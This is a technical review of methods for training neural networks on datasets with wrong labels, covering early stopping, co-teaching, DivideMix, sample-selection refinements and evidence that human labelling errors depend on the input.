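Memorizing wrong labels does not always harm a network. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) contrasts its conclusions with earlier analyses, in which fitting the wrong labels eventually makes a network worse. One of its tasks has 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 cars with random ones. A network could probably memorize the cars' labels without moving the boundary between cats and dogs much. The language models that memorized wrong sums and still added correctly may be a similar case.

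### Choosing when to stop

In practice, early stopping means setting aside some examples as a validation set and measuring the network's accuracy on them after every epoch. The program saves the best network so far and stops when a fixed number of epochs, called the patience, has passed without improvement. It then returns the saved network, not the last one.

The safest way to stop early is to use a validation set with clean labels. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) describes a method that keeps the network with the lowest error on clean validation data, then continues training it on examples judged to be safe. But practitioners often lack clean labels. A validation set split off from the training data has the same kinds of label error, and whether it can still be used to pick a good network depends on what those errors are.

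With two classes and random flips, a prediction disagrees with the given label if the prediction is wrong and the label is clean, or the other way round. If R is the true error rate, the measured error rate is

$$R(1-\varepsilon)+(1-R)\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,R.$$

The factor 1 − 2ε appears again, for the same reason, and shrinks the gap between two networks' measured errors. At ε = 0.2, a network with a true error of 10 per cent appears to have 26 per cent, and one with 5 per cent appears to have 23 per cent, so the better network still looks better. At ε = 0.45, the two figures are 46 and 45.5 per cent. On 1,000 validation examples, chance would typically shift that half-point gap by 0.7 points or more, so the worse network could easily appear better.

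Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove the corresponding formula for any number of classes. They also prove that the network with the lowest measured error is guaranteed to be the best one if and only if the noise is symmetric and the true class remains the most common label. In one example, they used noisy validation data to choose the depth of a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of simple tests to the input. With 42 per cent pair-flip noise, the chosen depth gave an accuracy 18 per cent below the best available.

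Neural networks did much better than this would suggest. On the same data, a network's measured and true accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch. Across ten datasets and six loss functions, using noisy validation data to decide when to stop worked as well as using clean data, or nearly as well, in 93 per cent of cases. Toner and Storkey cannot fully explain this result, which did not hold once the noise was strong enough to make a wrong class the most common label for some inputs.

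When an examiner makes systematic errors, a validation set with that examiner's labels can favour a network that copies them. Suppose 20 per cent of all answers are long and deserve to fail, and the examiner passes them but marks everything else correctly. A network that marks every answer correctly agrees with 80 per cent of the validation labels, while one that copies the examiner agrees with all of them. A larger validation set would favour the copy more reliably.

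The score on noisy validation data can be misleading even when it peaks at the right epoch. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2025) studies satellite images that each show several things but have only one label. When the missing labels are unrelated to the image, the expected score on noisy validation data is lower than the true score, but when they depend on the image, it is higher. The paper argues that the two scores still peak together late in the early-learning phase, so the peak can still be useful for choosing when to stop.

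Early stopping can also hurt accuracy if the patience, the number of epochs to wait for an improvement, is too short. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, Toner and Storkey's networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy reached 83.6 per cent when stopped early, using either clean or noisy validation data, and 84.5 per cent when trained to the end. With another loss function the gap was about four points. The patience of ten epochs was presumably too short in these cases. Overall, though, stopping on noisy data beat not stopping in three quarters of cases.

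### Stopping rules without a validation set

A validation set also takes examples away from training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave that uses only the training set and needs no clean labels. After each epoch it counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the last one:

$$PC_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,t}\neq\hat y_i^{\,t-1}\big].$$

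It averages this count over a few epochs and stops at the first minimum, again with some patience. While the network is learning shared patterns, its predictions settle and the count falls. When it starts fitting wrong labels, its predictions become unstable again, including those for clean examples. In one experiment, more than half of the clean examples no longer had a correct prediction for eight epochs in a row.

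On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent symmetric noise, Label Wave reached a test accuracy of 81.6 per cent. Using a noisy validation set to decide when to stop gave 80.3 per cent when the set took 5 per cent of the data and 77.4 per cent when it took 30 per cent. Across many datasets, networks and kinds of noise, including artificial instance-dependent noise and human errors, Label Wave came within one percentage point of the best epoch's test accuracy.

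Yuan, Feng and Liu warn that Label Wave may find no stopping point when there is very little noise or when other techniques already prevent memorization, though stopping may then be unnecessary. Errors that the network can learn smoothly are more worrying. If an examiner mislabels examples by a simple rule, the network may learn that rule along with everything else, without the disturbance that Label Wave detects.

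Baygorrea and Gomes tested a different signal, the statistical complexity of the network's predictions. A prediction's complexity is its normalized entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) multiplied by its normalized distance from an even spread. The product is zero when all classes are equally likely or when one class has all the probability, and it is highest somewhere in between. Their rule stops training when the average complexity over the training set peaks.

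With symmetric noise at rates up to 0.4, the peak came before memorization, and the rule did about as well as established ones. At rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the peak came at about epochs 20 and 32, well after memorization had begun. The balance at 1 − ε may explain the delay. At a noise rate of 0.8, a network that has learned only the shared patterns should give the true digit a probability of about 0.2, so it becomes confident only by memorizing. Under pair-flip noise, the peak came within the first two epochs, and other rules did better.

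Waiting for the training loss to level off before stopping is much worse. In the same experiments on MNIST, it lowered test accuracy by at least 12 percentage points.

Training accuracy could also be a guide if the noise rate, ε, is known. After five epochs, Baygorrea and Gomes's networks agreed with 79, 59, 39 and 20 per cent of the given labels at noise rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, almost exactly 1 − ε. Under random noise, agreement well above that level means the network is memorizing. But practitioners rarely know ε. Also, a rule that needs no clean labels may still have settings that someone tuned with them. Baygorrea and Gomes acknowledge that this applies to their own comparison, which used clean labels to rank 16 such rules.

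### Holding a network to its early predictions

Stopping early also ends whatever the network was still learning from the clean examples. Early-learning regularization, the method of Liu and colleagues, lets training continue but adds a term to the loss that discourages the network from departing from its earlier predictions:

$$L=L_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\big(1-p_i\cdot t_i\big),\qquad t_i\leftarrow\beta\,t_i+(1-\beta)\,p_i.$$

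The target t_i is a running average of the network's past outputs for example i. The parameter β sets how slowly this average changes, and λ sets the strength of the added term. The term falls as p_i and t_i agree more closely on one class.

Suppose a dog is wrongly labelled "cat", and both the current output and the target give "dog" a probability of 0.9. Cross-entropy contributes +0.9 to the gradient for the "dog" score, so on its own it would lower that score. The added term contributes −0.4λ. With λ = 3 the total is −0.3, and training raises the "dog" score despite the label. For a correctly labelled dog with the same output, the added term changes the gradient from −0.1 to −1.3, so clean examples continue to affect training after the network has nearly fitted them.

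On CIFAR-10 with a nominal 40 per cent symmetric noise, this raised test accuracy from 81.9 to 89.2 per cent. With 40 per cent asymmetric noise, accuracy rose from 80.1 to 90.1 per cent. It rose less, from 69.1 to 72.9 per cent, on Clothing1M, a million shopping photographs whose labels come from the surrounding text. The datasets differ in many ways, but errors from real text are probably easier to predict from the input, and the early predictions may already contain some of them.

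Liu and colleagues state that they assume the early targets do not overfit the wrong labels. If an early prediction is wrong, the added term can override a correct label. Suppose a dog is correctly labelled "dog", but the output and the target both give "cat" a probability of 0.9. Cross-entropy contributes −0.9 to the gradient for the "dog" score and the added term contributes +1.2, so training lowers that score. For the examiner's long answers, the label and an early prediction based on length would both be "pass", so the added term would strengthen the error.

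## How does small-loss selection work, and what does it wrongly throw away?

Early-learning regularization keeps every example in training, whereas small-loss selection drops the examples with the highest losses.

### Selection with a single network

The basic rule comes from self-paced learning, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2010 as a way to start a model on easy examples and move on to harder ones. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *MentorNet*, tested it on deep networks with wrong labels. Each example i gets a weight

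$$v_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \ell_i\le\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where ℓ_i is its current loss, and the network trains only on examples with weight 1. The threshold λ rises during training, so examples with higher losses join later.

For a fixed λ, this amounts to replacing each example's loss with min(ℓ_i, λ). The capped loss is flat above λ, so examples with a loss above λ have no gradient and don't affect the weights, while the rest are treated as before. Suppose λ = 2 and the network gives a picture's label a probability of 0.01. Its loss of 4.6 would normally make it one of the most influential examples in the batch, but under the cap it has no effect. This is the right outcome if the label is wrong, but it wastes a useful example if the picture is a correctly labelled dog that just looks unusual.

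Jiang and colleagues also trained a second network, called MentorNet, to set each example's weight. Its inputs include the example's loss, how that loss compares with recent losses, the label, and how far training has progressed. They trained it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with known true labels so that it could learn which combinations of inputs indicate a clean label. The weights were random for the first fifth of the main network's training, which gave that network time to learn common patterns.

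On CIFAR-10 with nominally 40 per cent symmetric label noise, a large network reached 69 per cent accuracy with ordinary training, 85 per cent with the self-paced rule and 89 per cent with learned weights. The weighting learned on CIFAR-10 also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, from 45 to 68 per cent. For a much smaller network on CIFAR-10, the same three methods gave 73, 74 and 76 per cent. That network reached only 83 per cent training accuracy even on clean labels, so there was probably little memorization of wrong labels for selection to prevent.

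The self-paced rule did not help in one test with real label errors. On photographs from 50 classes, collected through Google image search, it scored 57.6 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for ordinary training and 63.8 per cent for MentorNet.

### Co-teaching, step by step

A network that selects its own training examples can get into the feedback loop that Yuan and colleagues blamed for poor selection in language models. Co-teaching, the method of Han and colleagues, tries to break this loop with two networks, f and g, which have the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each batch of examples, the procedure is:

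1. Both networks compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Network f picks the fraction R(T) of the batch with the lowest loss under f, and g does the same with its own losses.
3. Network f takes a gradient step on the examples that g picked, and g takes one on the examples that f picked.

The keep rate R depends on the epoch T:

$$R(T)=1-\tau\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\right).$$

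Here τ is the share of examples the method eventually drops, which Han and colleagues set to the noise rate, and T_k is the number of epochs it takes to reach that share. With τ = 0.45, T_k = 10 and batches of 128, each network picks about 122 examples per batch at epoch 1, 99 at epoch 5 and 70 from epoch 10 onwards.

This schedule reverses that of self-paced learning, which starts with few examples and adds more. Han and colleagues reason that wrong labels do little harm at first, because the network has not begun to memorize them. The losses are also nearly uninformative then, so dropping many examples would help little. Later the network would memorize the wrong labels if it kept training on them, and by then it should be able to recognize them.

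From epoch 10, the method keeps 55 per cent of each batch, which is the share of clean labels in the whole dataset. But the number of clean labels in a batch of 128 varies, with a standard deviation of about 5.6, so some batches contain only 62. The 70 examples kept from such a batch must include at least eight wrong labels, even with a perfect ranking. On average, this variation alone puts about two wrong labels among the 70.

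Network g trains on the examples that f picks for it without checking them. The protection is indirect, because f keeps training on a wrong label it has begun to fit only if g also gives that label a low loss. Suppose each network gives a low loss to 20 per cent of the mislabelled examples. Both will give a low loss to only 4 per cent if their errors are independent, but to the full 20 per cent if their errors are identical, in which case the second network adds no protection.

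Han and colleagues expect two networks with different starting weights to learn different decision boundaries and so make different mistakes. They compare the exchange between the networks to students checking each other's exam papers. This expectation is an intuition rather than a measurement, and it is doubtful when both networks can learn the same bias from the same labels.

### The results from 2018

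Han and colleagues tested co-teaching with a nine-layer network. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. MentorNet here means the single-network, self-paced version.

| Noise | Standard training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 76.25% | 80.76% | 82.32% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 48.87% | 71.10% | 74.02% |
| Pair-flip, 45% | 49.50% | 58.14% | 72.62% |

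Under symmetric noise, most of the improvement came from selection itself, and the second network added only two or three percentage points, compared with more than 14 under pair-flip noise. Co-teaching helped much less on CIFAR-100, where it reached 34.81 per cent accuracy under pair-flip noise, compared with 31.99 per cent for standard training.

These figures are now out of date. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, list several methods that score above 96 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 50 per cent symmetric noise, although these use larger networks and additional techniques.

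The original experiments also gave co-teaching the true noise rate. When the rate is unknown, Han and colleagues suggest estimating it from a validation set. Too low an estimate can greatly reduce accuracy. On MNIST with 45 per cent pair-flip noise, accuracy was 87.63 per cent with τ set to the true rate, but 66.74 per cent with τ set to half that rate.

Dropping 1.25 times as many examples as the true noise rate implies raised accuracy to 97.89 per cent, but dropping 1.5 times as many lowered it to 69.47 per cent. At the 1.25 setting, the method keeps about 56 examples per batch, and nearly every batch contains at least that many clean ones. Handwritten digits are also highly redundant, so losing some clean examples does little harm. On a more varied dataset, the best setting would probably drop fewer examples.

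Another problem is that co-teaching was compared with standard training after 200 epochs, when the standard network had already memorized many wrong labels. Gui and colleagues report accuracy both at the last epoch and at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent pair-flip noise, co-teaching was ahead at the last epoch, with 71.76 per cent to 56.12, but standard training was ahead at the best validation epoch, with 83.20 per cent to 78.18. Under a nominal 50 per cent symmetric noise, the two were almost level at their best epochs.

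Pan and colleagues also chose the best validation epoch, but they used a different network and training settings, and co-teaching stayed ahead. It scored 87.58 per cent against 77.41 under 50 per cent symmetric noise, and 87.72 against 83.78 under 40 per cent asymmetric noise, which swaps similar classes. Published results conflict on whether co-teaching helps at all with the crowd-worker labels of CIFAR-10N. On the noisiest version, Pan and colleagues found a gain of about seven points, while Fan and Li reported co-teaching about five points below ordinary training. Small-loss selection can probably do more than early stopping, but how much more seems to depend heavily on the training recipe.

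### Changing how the method selects

Co-teaching uses the same hand-designed schedule for the share of examples kept during training on every dataset. *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) instead searches for a schedule that gives the lowest loss on clean validation data. It looks for schedules in which the share falls as the network's test accuracy peaks and may rise again later, in case too many examples have been dropped.

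The searched schedule worked well on simple data but was not reliable. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared it with co-teaching. On MNIST with 40 per cent asymmetric noise, the schedule scored 98.45 per cent and co-teaching 95.08 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent pair-flip noise, the schedule did worse, scoring 61.50 per cent against 72.81 per cent for co-teaching.

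Another weakness of co-teaching is that its two networks grow more alike. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) measured the difference between the networks' output probabilities during training on MNIST and found that it steadily shrank. Once the networks agree on nearly everything, exchanging the examples they select achieves little, and co-teaching works much like a single network selecting its own examples.

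Co-teaching+ adds a step before selection, discarding every example for which the two networks predict the same class. Each network then picks its low-loss examples from the remainder and passes them to the other. Training only on examples where they disagree keeps the networks different for longer. Selection by loss is still needed because many of these examples have wrong labels. An earlier method that trained on all of them performed poorly under heavy label noise.

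On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes, co-teaching+ reached 41.19 per cent accuracy under 50 per cent symmetric noise, compared with 37.09 per cent for co-teaching. Under 45 per cent pair-flip noise it reached 26.54 per cent, slightly below co-teaching's 27.41 and slightly above standard training's 26.14. Keeping the networks different therefore did not help much when mislabelled images from the same class all received the same wrong label. On this dataset, Yu and colleagues also had to use ordinary co-teaching for the first 100 of 200 epochs before adding the extra step.

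### DivideMix

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) replaces the fixed keep rate with one inferred from the losses, and still uses the examples that selection rejects. After a few epochs of ordinary training, each network computes the loss of every training example. The method then fits a mixture of two bell curves to these losses, assuming that clean examples cluster at low losses and mislabelled ones at high losses. The fitting alternates between estimating which curve each loss came from and adjusting the curves to match.

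The probability that an example is clean is the probability that its loss came from the lower curve:

$$w_i=\frac{\pi_1\,N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\,N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,N(\ell_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}.$$

N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and π₁ and π₂ are the sizes of the two groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and losses run from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.2 for clean examples, a mean of 0.8 for mislabelled ones, and a standard deviation of 0.15 for both. An example with a loss of 0.4 then has about a 93 per cent chance of being clean, and one with a loss of 0.6 has about a 7 per cent chance. The user doesn't have to supply the noise rate, because the fit estimates the group sizes.

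Examples with w above a threshold, usually 0.5, keep their labels, and the rest are treated as unlabelled. As in co-teaching, each network trains on the other's division of the data. The training target for a labelled example is a weighted average of its label (weight w) and the network's own prediction (weight 1 − w). The target for an unlabelled example is the average of both networks' predictions. The method then sharpens both targets by shifting probability towards the most likely class.

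Much of the benefit comes from reusing the rejected examples. Gui and colleagues tested their own selection method with and without a similar step. On CIFAR-10 with nominal 50 per cent symmetric noise, accuracy at the best epoch was 88.21 per cent when they trained only on the selected examples and 93.38 per cent when they also used the rest as unlabelled data. Under 40 per cent pair-flip noise, the gain was smaller, from 86.73 to 89.27 per cent.

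However, the mixture always splits the examples into two groups, and these could just as well be easy and hard examples as correctly and wrongly labelled ones. Li and colleagues also found that the method stopped working under asymmetric noise. After ten epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent asymmetric noise, the network had fitted many wrong labels and become overconfident. Most examples then had a loss near zero, so the losses did not form two distinct groups.

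They penalize confident predictions during these first epochs, which spreads the losses out again so that the mixture can separate them. The penalty does not remove the difficulty in every dataset. In the results that Fan and Li collected, DivideMix scored 74.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 with 50 per cent symmetric noise but only 52.3 per cent with 40 per cent pair-flip noise.

### When does low loss mark a clean label?

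The proof by Gui and colleagues requires each diagonal entry of the transition matrix to be the largest in its row and its column. The row condition makes the true class the most common label for examples of that class, so the ideal network predicts it correctly. Small-loss selection also needs the column condition, because correct predictions alone are not enough.

Suppose 40 per cent of dogs have the label "dog", 30 per cent "wolf" and 30 per cent "fox", while 55 per cent of wolves have the label "wolf" and 45 per cent "dog". The ideal network recognizes both animals. But among the pictures labelled "dog", a real dog has a loss of −ln 0.40, or 0.92, and a wolf has a loss of −ln 0.45, or 0.80, so small-loss selection would pick the wolf first. The column condition rules this case out, because it requires dogs to be more likely than any other animal to get the label "dog".

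Gui and colleagues also worked out how far a real network may be from the ideal one. Take a clean and a mislabelled example that share the given label k, and let j be the true class of the mislabelled one. The clean example is certain to have the lower loss if every output probability is within

$$\tfrac12\,(T_{kk}-T_{jk})$$

of the ideal network's. The factor of one half is there because the two probabilities can err towards each other.

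This explains much of why pair-flip noise is difficult. With ten classes and 45 per cent symmetric noise, T_kk is 0.55 and T_jk is 0.05, so the permitted error in the network's probabilities is 0.25. With 45 per cent pair-flip noise, T_jk is 0.45 for the class that supplies the wrong labels, which reduces the permitted error to 0.05, so the network has to be five times as accurate at the same noise rate.

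Gui and colleagues tested the effect of this distance by training on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a noisy CIFAR-10 training set, since more data should bring a network closer to the ideal one. With more data, the gap between the average losses of clean and mislabelled examples widened, and label precision rose. They acknowledge that a real network is unlikely to meet the requirement for every example. It is probably hardest to meet for unusual images, because the network has learned the least about them.

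### Ranking class by class

The theorem compares only examples with the same given label, while co-teaching ranks the whole batch together. Co-teaching can therefore rank a mislabelled example ahead of a clean one even when the noise meets the condition. Suppose 60 per cent of one class has wrong labels, spread evenly over nine others, and 45 per cent of the birds in the dataset are labelled "aeroplane". Under the ideal network, a clean example of the first class has a loss of 0.92, and a bird labelled "aeroplane" has a loss of 0.80, so a single ranking puts the bird ahead of the clean example. Ranking each given label separately compares the bird with real aeroplanes, whose loss is lower as long as most of them have clean labels.

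Gui and colleagues therefore rank the examples within each given label. They also use each example's average loss over all of training, because the loss at any one epoch fluctuates. The table gives label precision on CIFAR-10 when every method selects the same share of the data. In the last row, the noise relabels 40 per cent of the examples in five classes as a similar class, such as trucks as automobiles, and leaves the other five classes unchanged.

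| Noise | Co-teaching | Average loss, single ranking | Average loss, class by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, nominal 50% | 92.25% | 94.59% | 94.65% |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 81.36% | 84.60% | 84.68% |
| Similar classes, 40% | 90.58% | 91.98% | 94.96% |

Averaging the loss helped in every case. Ranking examples within each class made almost no difference when all classes were equally noisy, but added three points when noise differed between classes, as the theory predicts. However, the method needs a noise rate for each class, which is even harder to obtain than an overall rate.

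### Clean examples with a high loss

If a method keeps exactly as many examples as there are clean labels, each mislabelled example it keeps replaces a clean one. Co-teaching's label precision of 81.36 per cent under pair-flip noise therefore means that it also rejected nearly 19 per cent of the clean examples. A stricter cutoff keeps fewer mislabelled examples but throws away more clean ones.

The clean examples that small-loss selection rejects are those that are hard for the network to learn, such as a rocket in an unusual photograph, or those that belong to a rare class. Losing a few hundred typical sevens would hardly matter, but an unusual seven may be one of the few examples from which the network could learn where the class boundary lies.

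Small-loss selection can repeatedly reject correctly labelled examples from rare classes. Xia and colleagues point out that a high loss may mean that the label is wrong or that the network has rarely trained on similar examples. In the second case, if selection keeps rejecting the example, the network never trains on it and the loss stays high.

They demonstrated this on MNIST by removing 99 per cent of the images of the digits 0 to 4, so that these five classes made up about 1 per cent of the dataset, and then adding asymmetric noise. With 10 per cent noise, the rare classes accounted for 0.09 per cent of the examples that co-teaching selected, which means it had discarded most of the few images of those digits.

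### Giving rejected examples another chance

The repair that Xia and colleagues propose is to lower an example's score if the method has seldom selected it. Their rule averages the example's recent losses, after limiting the effect of outliers, and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. In one version the score is roughly

$$\text{score}_i=\bar\ell_i-c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4t)}{n_i}},$$

where t is the number of recent losses in the average, n_i is how many times the method has selected the example, and c sets the size of the allowance. The method selects the lowest scores. Suppose the allowance is 0.6 for an example with one previous selection. An example with nine selections then gets an allowance of 0.2. If their average losses are 1.3 and 1.0, their scores are 0.7 and 0.8, and the less familiar example goes first despite its higher loss.

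If the label is clean, its loss should then fall fairly quickly, and the example can qualify for selection. A wrong label should take longer to fit. The allowance has to be small because each trial also gives the network a chance to memorize a wrong label. Xia and colleagues tune it on a noisy validation set.

On the unbalanced MNIST data with 10 per cent noise, the rare classes' share of the selected examples rose from 0.09 to 0.60 per cent, which is still below their share of the data. Accuracy was nearly 30 points higher than with the earlier methods. On Clothing1M, the shopping photographs labelled from surrounding text, the gain over the best competing method was 1.28 points. On balanced data there may be no gain. Across eight versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Pan and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 75.80 per cent for this method and 76.03 per cent for ordinary co-teaching.

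Pan and colleagues concentrate on hard examples. Their method, confidence tracking, uses the direction in which the network's predictions are moving rather than the loss. Early in training on CIFAR-10N, some correctly labelled pictures of dogs had losses as high as those of cats mislabelled as dogs. But the probability of "dog", though still low, was rising faster than that of any other class for the real dogs, whereas "cat" was rising slightly faster than "dog" for the mislabelled cats.

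For each example, the method records the gap between the probability of the given label and that of every other class:

$$d_c(t)=p_{\text{given}}(t)-p_c(t).$$

It then applies a standard statistical test for an upward trend, which compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later gap is larger. If all the gaps are rising, the method accepts the label. Suppose a difficult picture is labelled "dog", and the probability of "dog" rises from 0.10 to 0.25 over several epochs while every other class stays level or falls. The loss is still 1.39, which might be above the cutoff, but the trend suggests that the label is clean.

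Confidence tracking adds examples to those that another method has already selected. Combined with a mixture model like the one in DivideMix, it raised the share of clean examples selected on CIFAR-100 from 69.3 to 82.4 per cent, averaged over four kinds of noise. Average accuracy across the eight datasets rose much less, from 76.85 to 78.46 per cent. The largest gain, about 3.5 points, came on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise. Pan and colleagues explain that the network quickly fits labels that are wrong in a consistent way, so the losses on those examples become hard to tell from the losses on difficult clean ones.

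Adding confidence tracking to the full DivideMix method improved results by only 0.2 to 0.5 points on two sets of real web images. DivideMix already trains on the rejected images without their labels, so confidence tracking probably had less to recover. The trend in confidence also has the same weakness as the loss if the network learns a labeller's errors early, because the probability of the wrong label would then rise fastest.

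### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Like much recent work, confidence tracking uses an example's history rather than its latest loss. *ChronoSelect* keeps four running averages of the network's past predictions for each example, from long-term to very recent. If the loss of these averages falls steadily from the longest-term to the most recent, the method treats the label as usable, without needing a noise rate or a loss threshold. Otherwise it ignores the label and trains the network only to give consistent predictions for altered versions of the image.

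The method also divides the usable examples by whether predictions for two altered versions of the image agree. An example counts as clean if they always agree and as a boundary case if they sometimes differ. The method trains on boundary cases with a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels, so it doesn't have to accept or reject every hard example outright. But the loss on a wrongly labelled example also falls as the network memorizes the label, so a steady decline is better evidence of a correct label early in training than late.

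Fan and Li address a different problem, which arises in methods that replace suspicious labels with the network's own predictions. DivideMix and its successors usually use one score to weight both labels, so the less weight they put on the given label, the more they put on the replacement. But the network that produces the replacement was trained on the same wrong labels. On CIFAR-100N, which has crowd-worker labels, Fan and Li looked at examples classified as probably clean based on their loss. The network's replacement matched the given label 99.7 per cent of the time but was correct for only 74.7 per cent of the examples. About a quarter of the given labels in this group were therefore wrong, and the network reproduced nearly all of these errors.

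Their method, TRACE, gives the given label a weight a and the replacement a separate weight b:

$$a=s_{\text{label}},\qquad b=(1-s_{\text{label}})\,s_{\text{replacement}}.$$

TRACE scores an example's given label using its loss, whether both networks predict the same class, and whether the example keeps the same neighbours from the early to the late layers of the network. It scores the replacement label by how confident the prediction is. If the given label scores 0.2, an older method would give the replacement a weight of 0.8. If the replacement scores 0.5, TRACE reduces that weight to 0.4, so the example counts for less overall in training.

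Adding TRACE to four existing methods raised their average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial noise. TRACE can hold back uncertain replacement labels but not confident, wrong ones, which made up 19.2 per cent of the replacements among CIFAR-100N examples whose labels appeared clean.

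## Does the order hold for the mistakes people make?

Most of the evidence so far comes from errors that researchers added at random, but people's errors are not random. A worker who labels one small, blurred truck "automobile" will probably do the same with the next one, and so will other workers. A network can learn this confusion from the pictures, without memorizing individual labels. Experiments with labels from crowd workers and web searches suggest that networks still tend to learn the true answers first, but by a smaller margin. They also suggest that low loss is a less reliable sign that a label is correct.

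### Where the losses overlap

*How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* compares the losses of clean and mislabelled examples at the point in training when the network predicts half of the given labels. On CIFAR-100 with 40 per cent symmetric noise, the losses of the two groups were well separated. With 40 per cent pair-flip noise, they overlapped so much that small-loss selection would accept many wrong labels. The losses also overlapped on FOOD-101N, a set of food photographs from the web, although only 18.4 per cent of its labels are wrong. Song and colleagues reproduce the two CIFAR-100 plots in their survey and conclude that small-loss selection does not work well when the losses overlap this much.

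The ideal network in Gui and colleagues' proof shows why the kind of noise matters so much. With 100 classes and a noise rate ε of 0.4, a clean example has a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, under both kinds of noise. A mislabelled example has a loss of −ln(0.4/99), or 5.51, under symmetric noise, but only −ln 0.4, or 0.92, under pair-flip noise. An unusual picture with a clean label can easily have a loss 0.4 higher than a typical one, but rarely 5 higher.

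Networks also fitted the wrong labels sooner under pair-flip noise. One stopping rule in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* ends training when the training error falls to the noise rate. That would be the ideal point to stop if the network fitted every clean label before any wrong one. The rule did worse than using clean validation data to decide when to stop, because networks don't follow that order strictly.

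### Do real errors depend on the input?

Pair-flip noise is still artificial, because chance decides which members of a class get the wrong label. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, devised a test of whether real errors work this way. Suppose that 60 per cent of shirts have the label "shirt" and nothing in a photograph predicts which ones. No network can then predict the given label of a new shirt more than 60 per cent of the time. Over all classes, its error on new noisy labels must be at least

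$$1-\sum_{p} w_p\,\max_q T_{pq},$$

where w_p is the share of examples in class p and T is the transition matrix, apart from chance variation in the test sample.

For Clothing1M, the shopping photographs labelled from surrounding text, this minimum is 38.17 per cent. Chen and colleagues trained a network on half a million of the photographs and tested it on the rest. Its error was 16.05 per cent, so it must have predicted many of the wrong labels from the photographs.

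Their figures also imply a minimum for how many wrong labels the network predicted. At most 61.83 per cent of the labels are clean, but the network's predictions matched 83.95 per cent of all labels. Even if it predicted every clean label, it must also have predicted wrong labels amounting to at least 22 per cent of the total, or about 58 per cent of all the wrong labels. These photographs were not in the training set, so the network could not have memorized their labels. The calculation relies on a transition matrix estimated from a smaller, carefully relabelled set. Several photographs of one product might also share the same text and wrong label, which would make the errors look more predictable than they are.

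Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two datasets labelled by crowd workers. For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each of the 50,000 training images, and each worker was wrong about 18 per cent of the time. All three agreed on 60.27 per cent of the images and gave the true label for 59.79 per cent, so they chose the same wrong label for about 240 images. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the other nine classes, this would happen for only three or four images.

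Confusion between whole classes could account for many of these errors. Workers often labelled trucks "automobile". To see whether the individual picture also mattered, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five groups of similar pictures and compared the workers' errors across groups. The groups differed far more than they would by chance if errors depended only on the class (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶).

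CIFAR-100N, which has one worker's label per image, gave the same overall result, but in about half of its 100 classes the errors showed no significant dependence on the picture. With only 500 labels per class, the test may have missed weaker effects. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, workers tended to choose "man" for pictures of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label is "flatfish".

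### Why people's errors are easy to learn

People make more mistakes on difficult items, and different people often make the same mistake. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example of errors that depend on an item's quality or difficulty. Similar items are difficult for similar reasons, so they tend to get the same wrong label.

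*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from a dataset of car photographs, where people rarely confuse a Honda Civic with a Honda Accord from the front, but the two look much alike from the side. Suppose that a fifth of the Civic pictures are side views, and that 60 per cent of these are labelled "Accord", compared with 5 per cent of the others. Only 16 per cent of all Civics are then mislabelled, and "Civic" is easily the most common label for them. But among the side views, the network is trained on 60 pictures labelled "Accord" for every 40 labelled "Civic".

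If the network can tell side views from front views, it will learn "Accord" as a shared pattern for side views. A network that has learned only such patterns gives "Accord" a probability of 0.6 for these pictures. The mislabelled side views then have a loss of 0.51 and the clean ones 0.92. Small-loss selection would keep the mislabelled pictures and reject the clean ones, although correct labels matter most for these side views.

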